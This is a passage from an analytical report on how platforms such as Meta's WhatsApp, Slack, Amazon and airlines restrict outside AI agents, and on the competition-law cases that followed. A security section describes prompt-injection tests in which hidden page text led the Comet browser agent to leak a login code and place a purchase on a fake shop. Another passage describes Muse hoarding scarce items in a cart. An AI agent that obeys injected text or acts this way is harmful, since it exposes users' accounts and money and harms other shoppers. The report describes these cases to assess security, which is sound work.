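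In mid-June, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for automated work, whether the work ran through its own tools or an outside program, but it suspended the plan two hours later. In October it introduced API credits worth $100 or $200 a month for subscribers to its Max plans, and up to $500 for a team, according to 凤凰网's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026). Subscribers can spend the credits in any outside program that accepts an API key. The credits help with occasional tasks, but usage of $1,000 a day would exhaust a $200 credit in less than five hours.

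Claude Code still has an advantage when a person is typing the requests. Two programmers doing the same amount of work may put similar demands on Anthropic's computers, but the one using Claude Code draws on a flat-rate plan, while the one using OpenCode pays by the token. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) argues that this protects Claude Code from better competitors. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product before shutting out open-source tools. He was working for OpenAI, a direct competitor, by then, but the price difference exists regardless of his motives.

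Anthropic can reply that a subscription is a discount on its own product and that it owes no one else the same discount. Some outside programs may also use more computing power for the same task, but an allowance measured in computing power would account for that without favouring Claude Code. Competition law would probably not require such an allowance, since OpenClaw and OpenCode can use many other models. The restriction still raises rivals' costs by more than the capacity problem explains.

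Google acted more harshly in February 2026, when it cut off subscribers who had used their Antigravity logins in OpenClaw, including some on its most expensive plan. Varun Mohan, who ran Antigravity, said that a surge of malicious use had degraded the service for everyone else and that capacity was limited. He acknowledged that some of these users had not known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access. If the users were ordinary customers sending too many requests, a warning and a rate limit would have protected the service without taking away something they had paid for. Stolen or resold accounts would justify an immediate block.

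*Gemini subscription access for third-party apps* reports that Google has not offered subscribers an approved alternative. It was written by the developer of Claudia, an assistant that works with Gemini if each user supplies an API key. Like Anthropic, Google restricts only access at the subscription price.

### Slack and workplace messages

Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, controls data that other companies' agents need. Salesforce also sells its own agents and an AI service that searches a company's Slack messages. On 29 May 2025, Slack changed its API terms to stop outside companies from copying messages in bulk or keeping them in a long-term index. Glean, which sells a search tool covering many workplace programs, warned its customers that the change would limit what they could do with their own data.

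Salesforce said it wanted to protect customer data as AI raised new questions about how companies handle it. The concern is legitimate because an outside index may still contain the old text after an employee deletes a message or leaves a private channel. But Slack's customers are businesses that can judge this risk, and Slack could have required outside companies to delete messages and update permissions whenever Slack did. Instead, it chose to offer a search service that outside AI can query without keeping the results. This protects privacy better than an index does, but a rival that cannot build its own index has to rely on Slack's search.

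Slack introduced a rate limit at the same time. Apps sold outside its marketplace can request a channel's history once a minute and get at most 15 messages each time, so an app would need about 46 days to read a million messages. Apps that a customer builds for its own use can make at least 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, and could read a million messages in about 20 minutes. Slack's servers can evidently handle the faster rate, so capacity does not explain the slower one. The limit gives commercial developers a strong reason to join the marketplace, where Slack can review their security and decide whether to admit them.

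Slack could have covered its costs by charging for bulk access, though a high enough charge can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. The dispute over WhatsApp's fees is about the same problem. A charge would not have solved the privacy problem, which Slack could have addressed by combining the deletion rules with outside audits and letting each employer decide whether to allow an index.

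## Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Slack slowed outside companies' access to its messages, but Meta removed rival AI assistants from WhatsApp altogether. Businesses use WhatsApp's API to connect their systems to the app, so that an airline, for example, can answer passengers there. OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and smaller companies such as Spain's Luzia used the same API to offer general-purpose assistants, so people could message ChatGPT much as they would a friend. Meta's terms did not restrict this use of the API.

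On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms to bar AI providers from the API if AI was the main service they offered. Businesses could still use AI in a supporting role, such as automated customer service, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025). The toner shop could keep a bot that answers questions about deliveries, but the office manager could no longer use WhatsApp to ask ChatGPT which toner to buy. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. After that, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant in the app. Meta set no standard that an outside assistant could meet to regain access.

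### From the ban to the interim order

The European Commission opened case AT.41034 on 4 December 2025 under Article 102 of the EU treaty, the general ban on abusing a dominant position, instead of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Meta is a gatekeeper under the DMA, but the law firm Steptoe points out that none of the DMA's listed duties fits the case. The DMA's messaging rule requires WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services and does not cover assistants.

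According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out its preliminary case, on 9 February 2026. The objections covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, where the national authority had already acted. Meta replied on 2 March and announced two days later that it would readmit rival assistants for a fee. On 15 April, the Commission sent supplementary objections, in which it treated the fee as equivalent to the ban and added Italy to the case. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

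The Commission wanted a more lasting arrangement, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the terms from before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the order would last until the end of the investigation or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

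Meta has charged assistant providers no fees in the EEA since 13 May, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). The order therefore mainly prolonged a temporary offer. Meta still admits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it, so the ban still applies in the United States and most other countries.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The appeal has not interrupted free access, which was still in place on 15 October. The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October, and its main investigation continues.

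### The two conditions for interim measures

The Commission can issue an order before it finishes an investigation if it shows an apparent infringement of competition law and an urgent need to act because competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm. Showing an apparent infringement requires less proof than a final decision does. The harm must be to competition in the market as a whole, so one company's lost sales are not enough.

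To show an apparent infringement, the European Commission first had to show that Meta was dominant. It found that Meta had apparently dominated consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). According to Steptoe, this finding rests on WhatsApp's large user base and strong network effects. People use WhatsApp because their friends do, so they cannot easily switch to another app.

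The Commission then found that Meta had apparently abused this position by refusing access to infrastructure it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. The *Android Auto* judgment also concerned a system built for outside apps. According to Steptoe, a dominant company that refuses access for the first time generally breaks the law only if rivals cannot compete without that access. The Commission can establish an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it has already given.

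Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether rival assistants really need WhatsApp, which may be the weakest part of the Commission's case. ChatGPT has its own app and website, so people can easily get it without WhatsApp. A small, little-known company gains much more from being available in an app its customers already use every day, so the Commission's argument is stronger for Luzia than for OpenAI.

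The Commission argued that the case was urgent because Meta had shut out rivals while the market was still forming and small companies could still challenge large ones. Ribera warned that the market could "tip", with so many users settling on one assistant that others could no longer catch up. A final decision several years later could reopen WhatsApp but might come too late for companies that had already given up.

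This is a prediction, and the Commission's announcement gives no figures for the users or revenue that assistants lost. However, there is some evidence of immediate effects. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft stopped offering their chatbots on WhatsApp after the ban.

Waiting could also do more harm than acting early. Some rivals might no longer exist by the time the Commission acted, whereas a mistaken early order would leave Meta with extra traffic and some lost fees for up to three years. Ribera also stressed that Meta did not have to build anything new, only return to its earlier practice.

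The Commission rarely orders interim measures. Rogers and Fila's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes this largely to a belief that the conditions are hard to meet. The only other such order under the current rules was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, over exclusivity clauses in contracts with six customers. Broadcom settled about a year after that case opened and agreed to suspend the clauses for seven years. The court suspended a 2001 order against IMS Health, made under earlier rules, within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. Steptoe expects Meta to dispute irreparable harm too, by arguing that the market for assistants is not about to tip.

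### How a fee can work like a ban

Meta charged AI providers for each message their assistants sent in reply to a user, so a provider paid three times for an answer split into three messages. The table shows the cost of a regular user who receives ten replies a day, or 300 a month. The fees for Italy come from Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third-party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*, those for Europe as a whole from Dataconomy, and those for Brazil from Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*.

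| Market | Fee per reply | Cost of 300 replies | When Meta charged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €0.0572 | €17.16 | 16 February to 12 May 2026 |
| Europe, depending on the country | €0.0490–0.1323 | €14.70–39.69 | 11 March to 12 May 2026 |
| Brazil | $0.0625 | $18.75 | From 11 March 2026 |

A company that offers its assistant for free would have to pay the fee from other funds, and even a $20 monthly subscription would barely cover it in Brazil. Meta (2026) estimates that a reply from another company's AI costs about 2 cents with a simpler model and 9 cents with a more complex one. Adding 6.25 cents would roughly quadruple the cost of a simple reply and raise the cost of a complex one by about 70%.

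The fee also applied only to assistants. From November 2024 until the end of September 2026, Meta let businesses reply to customers for free. An airline's customer service bot could send a reply for free while Meta was charging at least €0.049 for the same kind of message from an assistant in Europe.

Meta began charging all other businesses for replies on 1 October. It planned to charge the same rate as for routine notifications, which cost 0.68 cents each in Brazil in July. If neither rate has changed much since, a reply from an assistant in Brazil costs about nine times as much as one from a shop. A fee per message already accounts for any difference in how many messages chatbots and shops send.

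The price of Meta's own AI agent for businesses also suggests that delivering a message costs Meta little, and much less than it charged assistant providers in Europe. A typical reply from the agent costs a business 4 to 5 cents, which covers both running the AI and delivering the message. The lowest European fee for assistants was about 6 cents, at the exchange rate Meta used for Italy, and covered delivery alone. The two prices never applied in Europe at the same time, because Meta introduced the agent after it had stopped charging assistants there.

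Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", although Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, notes that she gave no details. Her claim probably doesn't hold for every type of assistant. Sending a user five replies a month would have cost a provider between €0.25 and €0.66, so a company could have stayed on WhatsApp by strictly limiting free use, though it would then have offered a limited assistant alongside Meta AI. Providers of the assistants most likely to threaten Meta AI would also have paid the most, because the bill grows with each message.

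The Commission could have ordered access for a reasonable fee instead of free access. It would then have had to work out Meta's costs while the market was changing, and Meta could have disputed every figure. Free access was simpler to enforce because it had been Meta's own policy. For a permanent solution, charging assistants the same rate as other businesses would be fairer to Meta. At Brazil's July rate for notifications, 300 replies would cost $2.04.

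### Meta's reasons

Meta's most concrete argument was that general-purpose assistants strained its systems. It told Brazil's competition authority in December 2025 that they generated far more messages than ordinary customer service and had caused system failures at least three times, according to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move*. Three recorded failures are real evidence, but how long they lasted and how many people they affected also matter.

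However, the ban was poorly suited to that problem. It depended on what a bot was for, regardless of how many messages it sent. An assistant with a few hundred users had to leave, while a large retailer could keep a customer service bot that handled millions of conversations. Meta could have limited each provider's messages per minute, required advance notice of large increases or suspended a provider that caused a failure. Meta also readmitted assistants for a fee, which suggests that its systems could handle at least some of them. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected the argument that technical pressure justified the exclusion.

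Meta also said that it had never designed the API for this kind of use. A company can normally decide what its product is for, and a customer service interface may be a poor fit for long conversations with a chatbot. But Meta had let assistants use the API this way, and its terms contained no such limit until October 2025. The new limit also closely matched Meta's commercial interests, since it excluded ChatGPT, which competes with Meta AI, but still allowed bots that don't, such as those that track parcels.

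After the June order, Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use "the paid-for WhatsApp Business product for free", at the expense of European businesses that pay. This was misleading because, at the time, businesses paid to send advertisements and other messages that started a conversation, but replies were free for everyone. An assistant that only answers its users sends no other kind of message, so the order gave OpenAI the same price for replies as other businesses.

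The complaint has been stronger since 1 October, because shops in the EU now pay for replies and OpenAI does not. Meta created that difference by raising its prices while the order was in force. Still, a long investigation could leave small businesses paying for a service that some of the world's richest companies get for free. That is a good reason for the Commission to finish quickly or let Meta charge everyone the same rate.

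The order also helps companies much smaller than OpenAI. Ribera said that half of the complainants were American AI companies, and she named Luzia and Poke as examples of smaller assistants on WhatsApp. A fee per message hurts them more than OpenAI, which can cover losses on WhatsApp with other income. If Meta had objected mainly to large companies using its servers for free, it could have exempted providers below a certain volume.

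### No evidence of harm to users

Meta appears to have offered no evidence that the excluded assistants harmed their users. MLex, the Commission and the Brazilian authority report Meta's arguments about system load, fees and whether assistants need WhatsApp at all, but none about fraud, leaks of personal data or dangerous advice. The argument about system load comes closest to a claim of harm, since an overloaded service may delay other people's messages, but that harm comes from the volume of traffic.

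Meta could reasonably have objected that someone might set up a fake ChatGPT account on WhatsApp to collect what people type, and that users may tell an assistant things they would never tell a shop. Checking providers' identities and requiring clear privacy notices would address both problems without excluding every provider. The ban was also a poor way to protect privacy, because it still allowed customer service bots that pass messages to outside AI companies.

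### How Italy and Brazil differed

The Italian competition authority acted before the Commission and had wider concerns. In July 2025, it began investigating whether Meta was using WhatsApp's popularity to push Meta AI by building it into the app, according to Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals*. The authority added the ban on rivals to that investigation in November and ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December.

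Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains that when the authority proposed that order, it also wanted to stop Meta from changing WhatsApp in ways that make Meta AI more prominent at rivals' expense. The Commission's order covers only access to the API, so Meta can comply and still give Meta AI the most prominent place in the app, while users have to find ChatGPT among their contacts.

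Meta responded to the Italian order by introducing its first fee for assistants. It argued in effect that a duty to provide access did not mean access had to be free. The Commission later avoided this problem by requiring free access in its own order, which now covers Italy too.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, suspended Meta's new terms in January 2026 in response to complaints from Luzia and Zapia, a Colombian-backed assistant. Its tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension on 4 March. Meta argued that chatbots could overload its systems and that their developers did not need WhatsApp to compete. The tribunal concluded that excluding all chatbots would be disproportionate. Pattison and colleagues propose that restrictions on agents also be judged on proportionality. WhatsApp is harder to avoid in Brazil than in most countries, since 99% of smartphone owners there have it installed.

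A week later, Meta began charging assistants in Brazil its rate for advertising messages. CADE treated this fee as a breach of its existing order, whereas the Commission had to send new objections to address the fee in Europe. Meta replied that the order did not forbid charging and that the fee was reasonable and in line with other platforms' prices. In April, CADE's tribunal rejected this argument and referred to "constructive refusal to deal", in which a company offers access on terms so costly that they have the same effect as a refusal. It upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta fully complied, and said Meta also had to help the excluded chatbots resume their services.

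CADE ruled against the fee more quickly than the Commission did but has had less success in ending it. Meta's price page still listed a charge for Brazil on 15 October, almost six months after the ruling. In Türkiye, where the competition authority ordered interim measures in May, Meta has let assistants reply for free since October.

The size of the penalties may help explain the difference between Brazil and Europe. Brazil's fine is roughly $50,000 a day, at about five reais to the dollar. Meta would recover that from the fee on 800,000 replies, in a country where WhatsApp has more than 150 million users. The Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys an order. The Next Web's *The EU just ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back* gives Meta's annual revenue as about $187 billion, so the maximum would be over $25 million a day, or about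 500 times Brazil's fine.

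## Amazon and other sites that block shopping agents

In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a new Meta agent that can shop for its users, while Meta was still defending its own ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp. By then, Amazon had been in court for most of a year trying to block Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

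Suppose the office manager signs in to Amazon in Comet and asks the assistant to find toner for under 80 dollars. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. Software there works out the next step, such as typing "toner" into the search box, and sends an instruction back to her computer. The browser carries out the instruction, Amazon returns a new page, and the assistant takes another screenshot. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon's only through the user's computer. The court later decided the appeal on that basis.

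To Amazon, a visit from Perplexity's assistant looks like an ordinary customer using a browser. Browsers send each website a "user-agent string", a short label that names the software. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. An agent maker that expects to be blocked has little reason to identify its agent. But if a shop cannot recognise agents, it also cannot apply milder rules to them, such as a limit on requests.

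### Amazon's complaints and Perplexity's reply

Amazon's main complaint is that Comet shops without disclosing that it is an agent. In late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon argues that agents should work openly and accept a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

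Amazon also objects that Comet sends sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity replies that it stores login details on the user's own device (LexisNexis). Both may be right, because a screenshot sent to the servers could show a customer's address and past orders even if her password never leaves her computer.

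The other complaints concern Amazon's business more than its customers' safety. Amazon says that the assistant may miss the best price or product and bypasses the personalised shopping experience Amazon has built. In its lawsuit, Amazon adds that advertisers pay only for views by people, so it has to detect and exclude views by agents. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could exclude those views easily, so this complaint supports requiring agents to identify themselves rather than banning them.

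Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, and compares the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address (ZwillGen). It says Amazon's real concern is losing advertising. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent looking for the cheapest suitable toner has no reason to favour a sponsored listing. If such agents took over 5% of the shopping that generates this advertising revenue, Amazon could lose about $3.4 billion a year.

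Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its own assistants. Amazon had one called Rufus when it sued. In May 2026 it replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which appears by default in the search bar (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026)). Another Amazon tool, Buy For Me, buys goods from other companies' websites. In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for Buy For Me without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Amazon is consistent in now asking other agent makers to honour the same kind of opt-out, but it did not always give shops the advance notice it expects from Meta and Perplexity.

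### The lawsuit up to the August ruling

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A company can sue under it if the access caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supported that view, because it let a platform revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins (Mondaq). On 30 March, the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction for the duration of the appeal (Kaizen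 (2026)).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the browser maker Mozilla backed Perplexity in the case, while the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, backed Amazon. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's reading of the law could also apply to journalists and researchers. They often study online platforms with automated tools that work through volunteers' accounts, much as Comet works through a shopper's.

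The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The three judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company. They treated the assistant, however advanced, as a tool the customer uses to enter Amazon's computers from her own, so she is the one who accesses them. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the outside company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

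The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's reading might have exposed customers to prosecution for using an AI browser. Amazon's claim under the California law failed for much the same reason as the federal one.

The court then considered who would suffer more from an injunction. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

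### What the ruling left open

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two computer-access laws on the evidence so far. The ruling does not give shopping agents a right to access Amazon's site, and Amazon can still try to detect Comet and block it. The judges said the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

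A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate its customers through its terms of service. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for customers. If the office manager is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon might bring a claim against her instead of Perplexity. Amazon is unlikely to sue her over a toner purchase, but it could close her account.

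Amazon can also bring other claims against Perplexity. Ropes & Gray list breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here Amazon's servers). They point to LinkedIn's case against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles. hiQ won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

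A contract claim against Perplexity is less straightforward, because Amazon's terms are an agreement with its customers. Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself, or claim instead that Perplexity had wrongly led customers to break them.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September, and the case returned to San Francisco.

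In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of its own servers. The accusation is unproven, but evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the main factual basis for the August ruling.

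### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, a few days after Meta launched it. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's Conditions of Use.

Amazon's objections resembled those it had made to Comet. It said that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods, because it used them from secure storage. Both accounts could be true, because Meta can store a password without letting the AI model read it. This makes it harder for hidden text to trick the model into revealing the password, but an agent that is already signed in can still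 place a bad order.

Amazon had blocked agents before, with less difficulty. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away, either all at once or individually by name. According to Modern Retail (2025), Amazon added ChatGPT's agent for fetching live web pages to its file in November 2025. It could do this because OpenAI had given the agent a public name. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse had no such name, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead.

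Manic also suggests that Amazon could no longer use the CFAA, which probably overstates the August ruling. Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, whereas Comet works through the customer's own browser. If Muse contacts Amazon directly from Meta's cloud, it may be the kind of agent for which the judges left the CFAA question open, and Amazon might have a stronger computer-access case against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

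### Deliberate and accidental blocks

Other companies, including some banks, introduced restrictions that autumn. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026) summarises reports about Delta and Yelp. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes how several retailers' policies differ.

| Company | What it restricts | What outside agents can still do |
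|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Browsing and buying | Nothing |
| eBay | Orders without human review, unauthorised scraping | Search and some assisted browsing |
| Delta | Booking tickets | Not given |
| United Airlines | Booking, changing or servicing tickets without authorisation | Not given |
| Yelp | Access by agents whose makers do not pay | Use its data under a paid licence |
| Target | Some browsing | Browse in other cases |
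| Shopify | No general block | Buy from a catalogue of a billion listings |

eBay's rule on orders is milder than Amazon's ban. An agent can find a watch and prepare the purchase as long as a person reviews the order. That review would catch many mistaken purchases, though it would not prevent an agent from leaking data.

Why Muse lost access to eBay is less clear. One user had relied on Muse for several weeks for a daily list of watches for sale, until Muse reported that eBay had blocked it. The Verge found in November that Muse's access was inconsistent and that it sometimes sent users to other websites that copied eBay's listings. eBay said that it had no blanket ban and that it blocked unauthorised scraping when detected. It did not explain what had happened to Muse, so eBay may have decided to block Muse specifically, or a general anti-scraping system may have blocked it.

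United was more explicit, changing its contract with passengers on 11 November to ban unauthorised agents and reserving the right to cancel any ticket they book. Delaware Public Media's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026) lists United's concerns as exposed personal data and unintended purchases. United also argues that federal rules require passengers to make certain statements at check-in that they cannot delegate to software. But an airline could let an agent book the flight and ask the passenger to make those statements herself. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) also reports a commercial motive. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers.

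Yelp's restriction is mainly about payment. Yelp invested in collecting its listings and reviews, so it has a reasonable case for charging companies that build products on them. But a high price could exclude small agent makers, as with Meta's fee on WhatsApp.

Some sites block shopping agents by accident. Websites have long used systems that detect unusually fast or regular behaviour and ask visitors to prove they are human. These systems can block an agent that is buying toner for a real customer because it behaves like a scraper or fraudster. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026) reports that this has happened on Walmart's website, although Walmart is Meta's partner. Users have also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak, but a failed visit alone does not show that either company decided to exclude agents.

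Shops can fix accidental blocks if they have a reliable way to recognise approved agents, such as a cryptographic signature. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for how agents communicate with businesses. Identification will also make it easier for shops to block agents deliberately.

### The security case

Amazon has good reason to worry about browser agents. They read text written by strangers while signed in to their users' accounts, which exposes them to prompt injection. In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a comment on a web page and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, found a login code in the user's email and posted it where an attacker could read it. In another test that month, the security company Guardio asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart website. In some attempts,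 Comet completed the order with the user's saved card details.

Both tests used early versions of Comet, and neither shows how often customers lose money this way. The best recent models resist injected text much better, but resistance varies widely, so a shop would have to test each agent.

Amazon's ban would not have stopped either attack, because both took place on other websites. But it protects Amazon accounts from an agent that an attacker has misled elsewhere. It also protects customers from hostile text that outside sellers or other customers could put in Amazon's product listings and reviews. Such text could lead an agent to buy an overpriced product or send a gift card to a stranger. A fraudulent order may also cost Amazon a refund, so Amazon bears some of the risk that the customer and the agent maker create.

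Amazon could reduce this risk with milder measures. It could let identified agents search for products but require the customer to approve the basket, price and delivery address in Amazon's own app. It could also ban agents from changing passwords or adding addresses. An agent that can read a customer's past orders might still disclose them. Amazon could address that by letting agents use the catalogue without access to the customer's account, and having the customer sign in only to pay.

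Muse has caused at least one problem for other shoppers. The RealReal sells second-hand designer goods and often has only one of each item. The Verge found in October that Muse could reserve an item by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart, which kept it from other buyers. A person could do this by hand, but few would have the patience. The RealReal responded by updating its bot detection system. Limiting how often any customer can reserve the same item would also work, and the shop would not need to know whether the customer uses an agent.

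The security evidence therefore supports requiring agents to identify themselves, testing them and limiting what they can do. It supports a ban on all outside agents, including those that only compare prices, much less strongly. The case for a ban would be stronger if Amazon showed that outside agents cause more fraud than people or its own assistants do, and that customer approval does not prevent that fraud.

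### What US competition law would require

A ban may be legal even if it is broader than safety requires. US law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, and *Trinko* confirmed that this usually includes rivals. If a small toner shop turns away agents, an office manager can order from another shop, so the first shop loses a sale and competition between agents hardly changes.

A challenge to Amazon would probably rely on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. Perplexity would first have to define a market and prove that Amazon has monopoly power in it. By common estimates, Amazon makes about 40% of US online retail sales, but courts in the Ninth Circuit usually look for a share of at least 65%. The Federal Trade Commission, which sued Amazon in 2023 over other conduct, proposed a narrower market of "online superstores", where Amazon's share would be higher.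 Perplexity would need a court to accept a similarly narrow market, or show that Amazon was close to monopolising the market for shopping agents.

Monopoly power would not be enough, because Perplexity would also have to prove that Amazon used it to exclude competition. Courts rarely treat a refusal to deal as exclusion. The main exception comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Aspen Skiing* decision, in which the owner of three ski areas ended a joint ticket with its only local rival. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit described three features of such cases:

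- The company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement with its rival.
- Its only conceivable reason was to give up short-term profit in order to exclude the rival and earn more later.
- It already sold the product in question to other, similar customers.

In a US refusal-to-deal case against Amazon, Perplexity would struggle to show an earlier arrangement, a sacrifice of profit or discriminatory treatment. Amazon had never agreed to admit Perplexity's agents and had asked it to stop before Comet existed. Meta had let assistants use WhatsApp's API before it banned them, so a US case against Meta would at least start with an earlier arrangement. Amazon may lose some sales by refusing agents, but it also protects its advertising income immediately. That motive weakens Amazon's claim to be acting for safety, but it could help Amazon in a refusal-to-deal case because it is a reason other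 than sacrificing profit to exclude a rival. Amazon also refuses other companies' agents, including those from Google and OpenAI, so Perplexity cannot easily claim that it was singled out. That claim would become stronger if Amazon later admitted one partner's agent and refused a comparable one.

Amazon has its own assistant, which makes its motive for blocking other agents more suspicious but does not change these requirements. US law has no general rule that a company must treat a rival's product as favorably as its own. The EU's *Android Auto* judgment might help a rival more, but it concerned a system that Google had built for outside apps, whereas Amazon built its store for human shoppers.

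Perplexity could instead argue that Amazon restricts its customers by letting them shop only if they do not use a rival's agent. The Ninth Circuit's view that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon fits this argument. Courts can be stricter about such conditions than about a simple refusal to deal. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. But Amazon's customers remain free to use Comet in every other shop, so Perplexity would have to show that losing access to Amazon alone keeps agents from competing effectively. Congress could avoid these difficulties by creating a legal right to delegate tasks to an agent, as the proposed AI AGENT Act would.

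If several companies agreed to refuse agents, Section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply. A plaintiff would have to prove the agreement, but not that any of the companies was a monopolist. Amazon, eBay, Delta and United all acted within a few months, but similar behaviour at about the same time is not enough to prove an agreement. Each had its own reasons to keep control of its customers, and a company that sees a competitor block Muse can copy the decision without discussing it. The differences between their policies also make a common plan less likely. A plaintiff would need better evidence, such as messages between the companies or a refusal that made business sense only if the others refused too.

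Courts condemn some group boycotts outright, particularly when the members together control something rivals need to compete. In other cases, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The standard that Meta, Walmart and Stripe are working on could be lawful and useful if any agent maker can adopt it. It would be much harder to defend if the companies agreed to refuse every agent that did not use it, including agents that met the same safety requirements in another way.

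## Banks and agents that act on customer accounts

About three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, JPMorgan Chase announced that it was keeping outside agents out of its customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October 2026, "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in." Customers can usually return a mistaken purchase, but money that an agent transfers to the wrong person may be gone within minutes.

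### What the banks still allow

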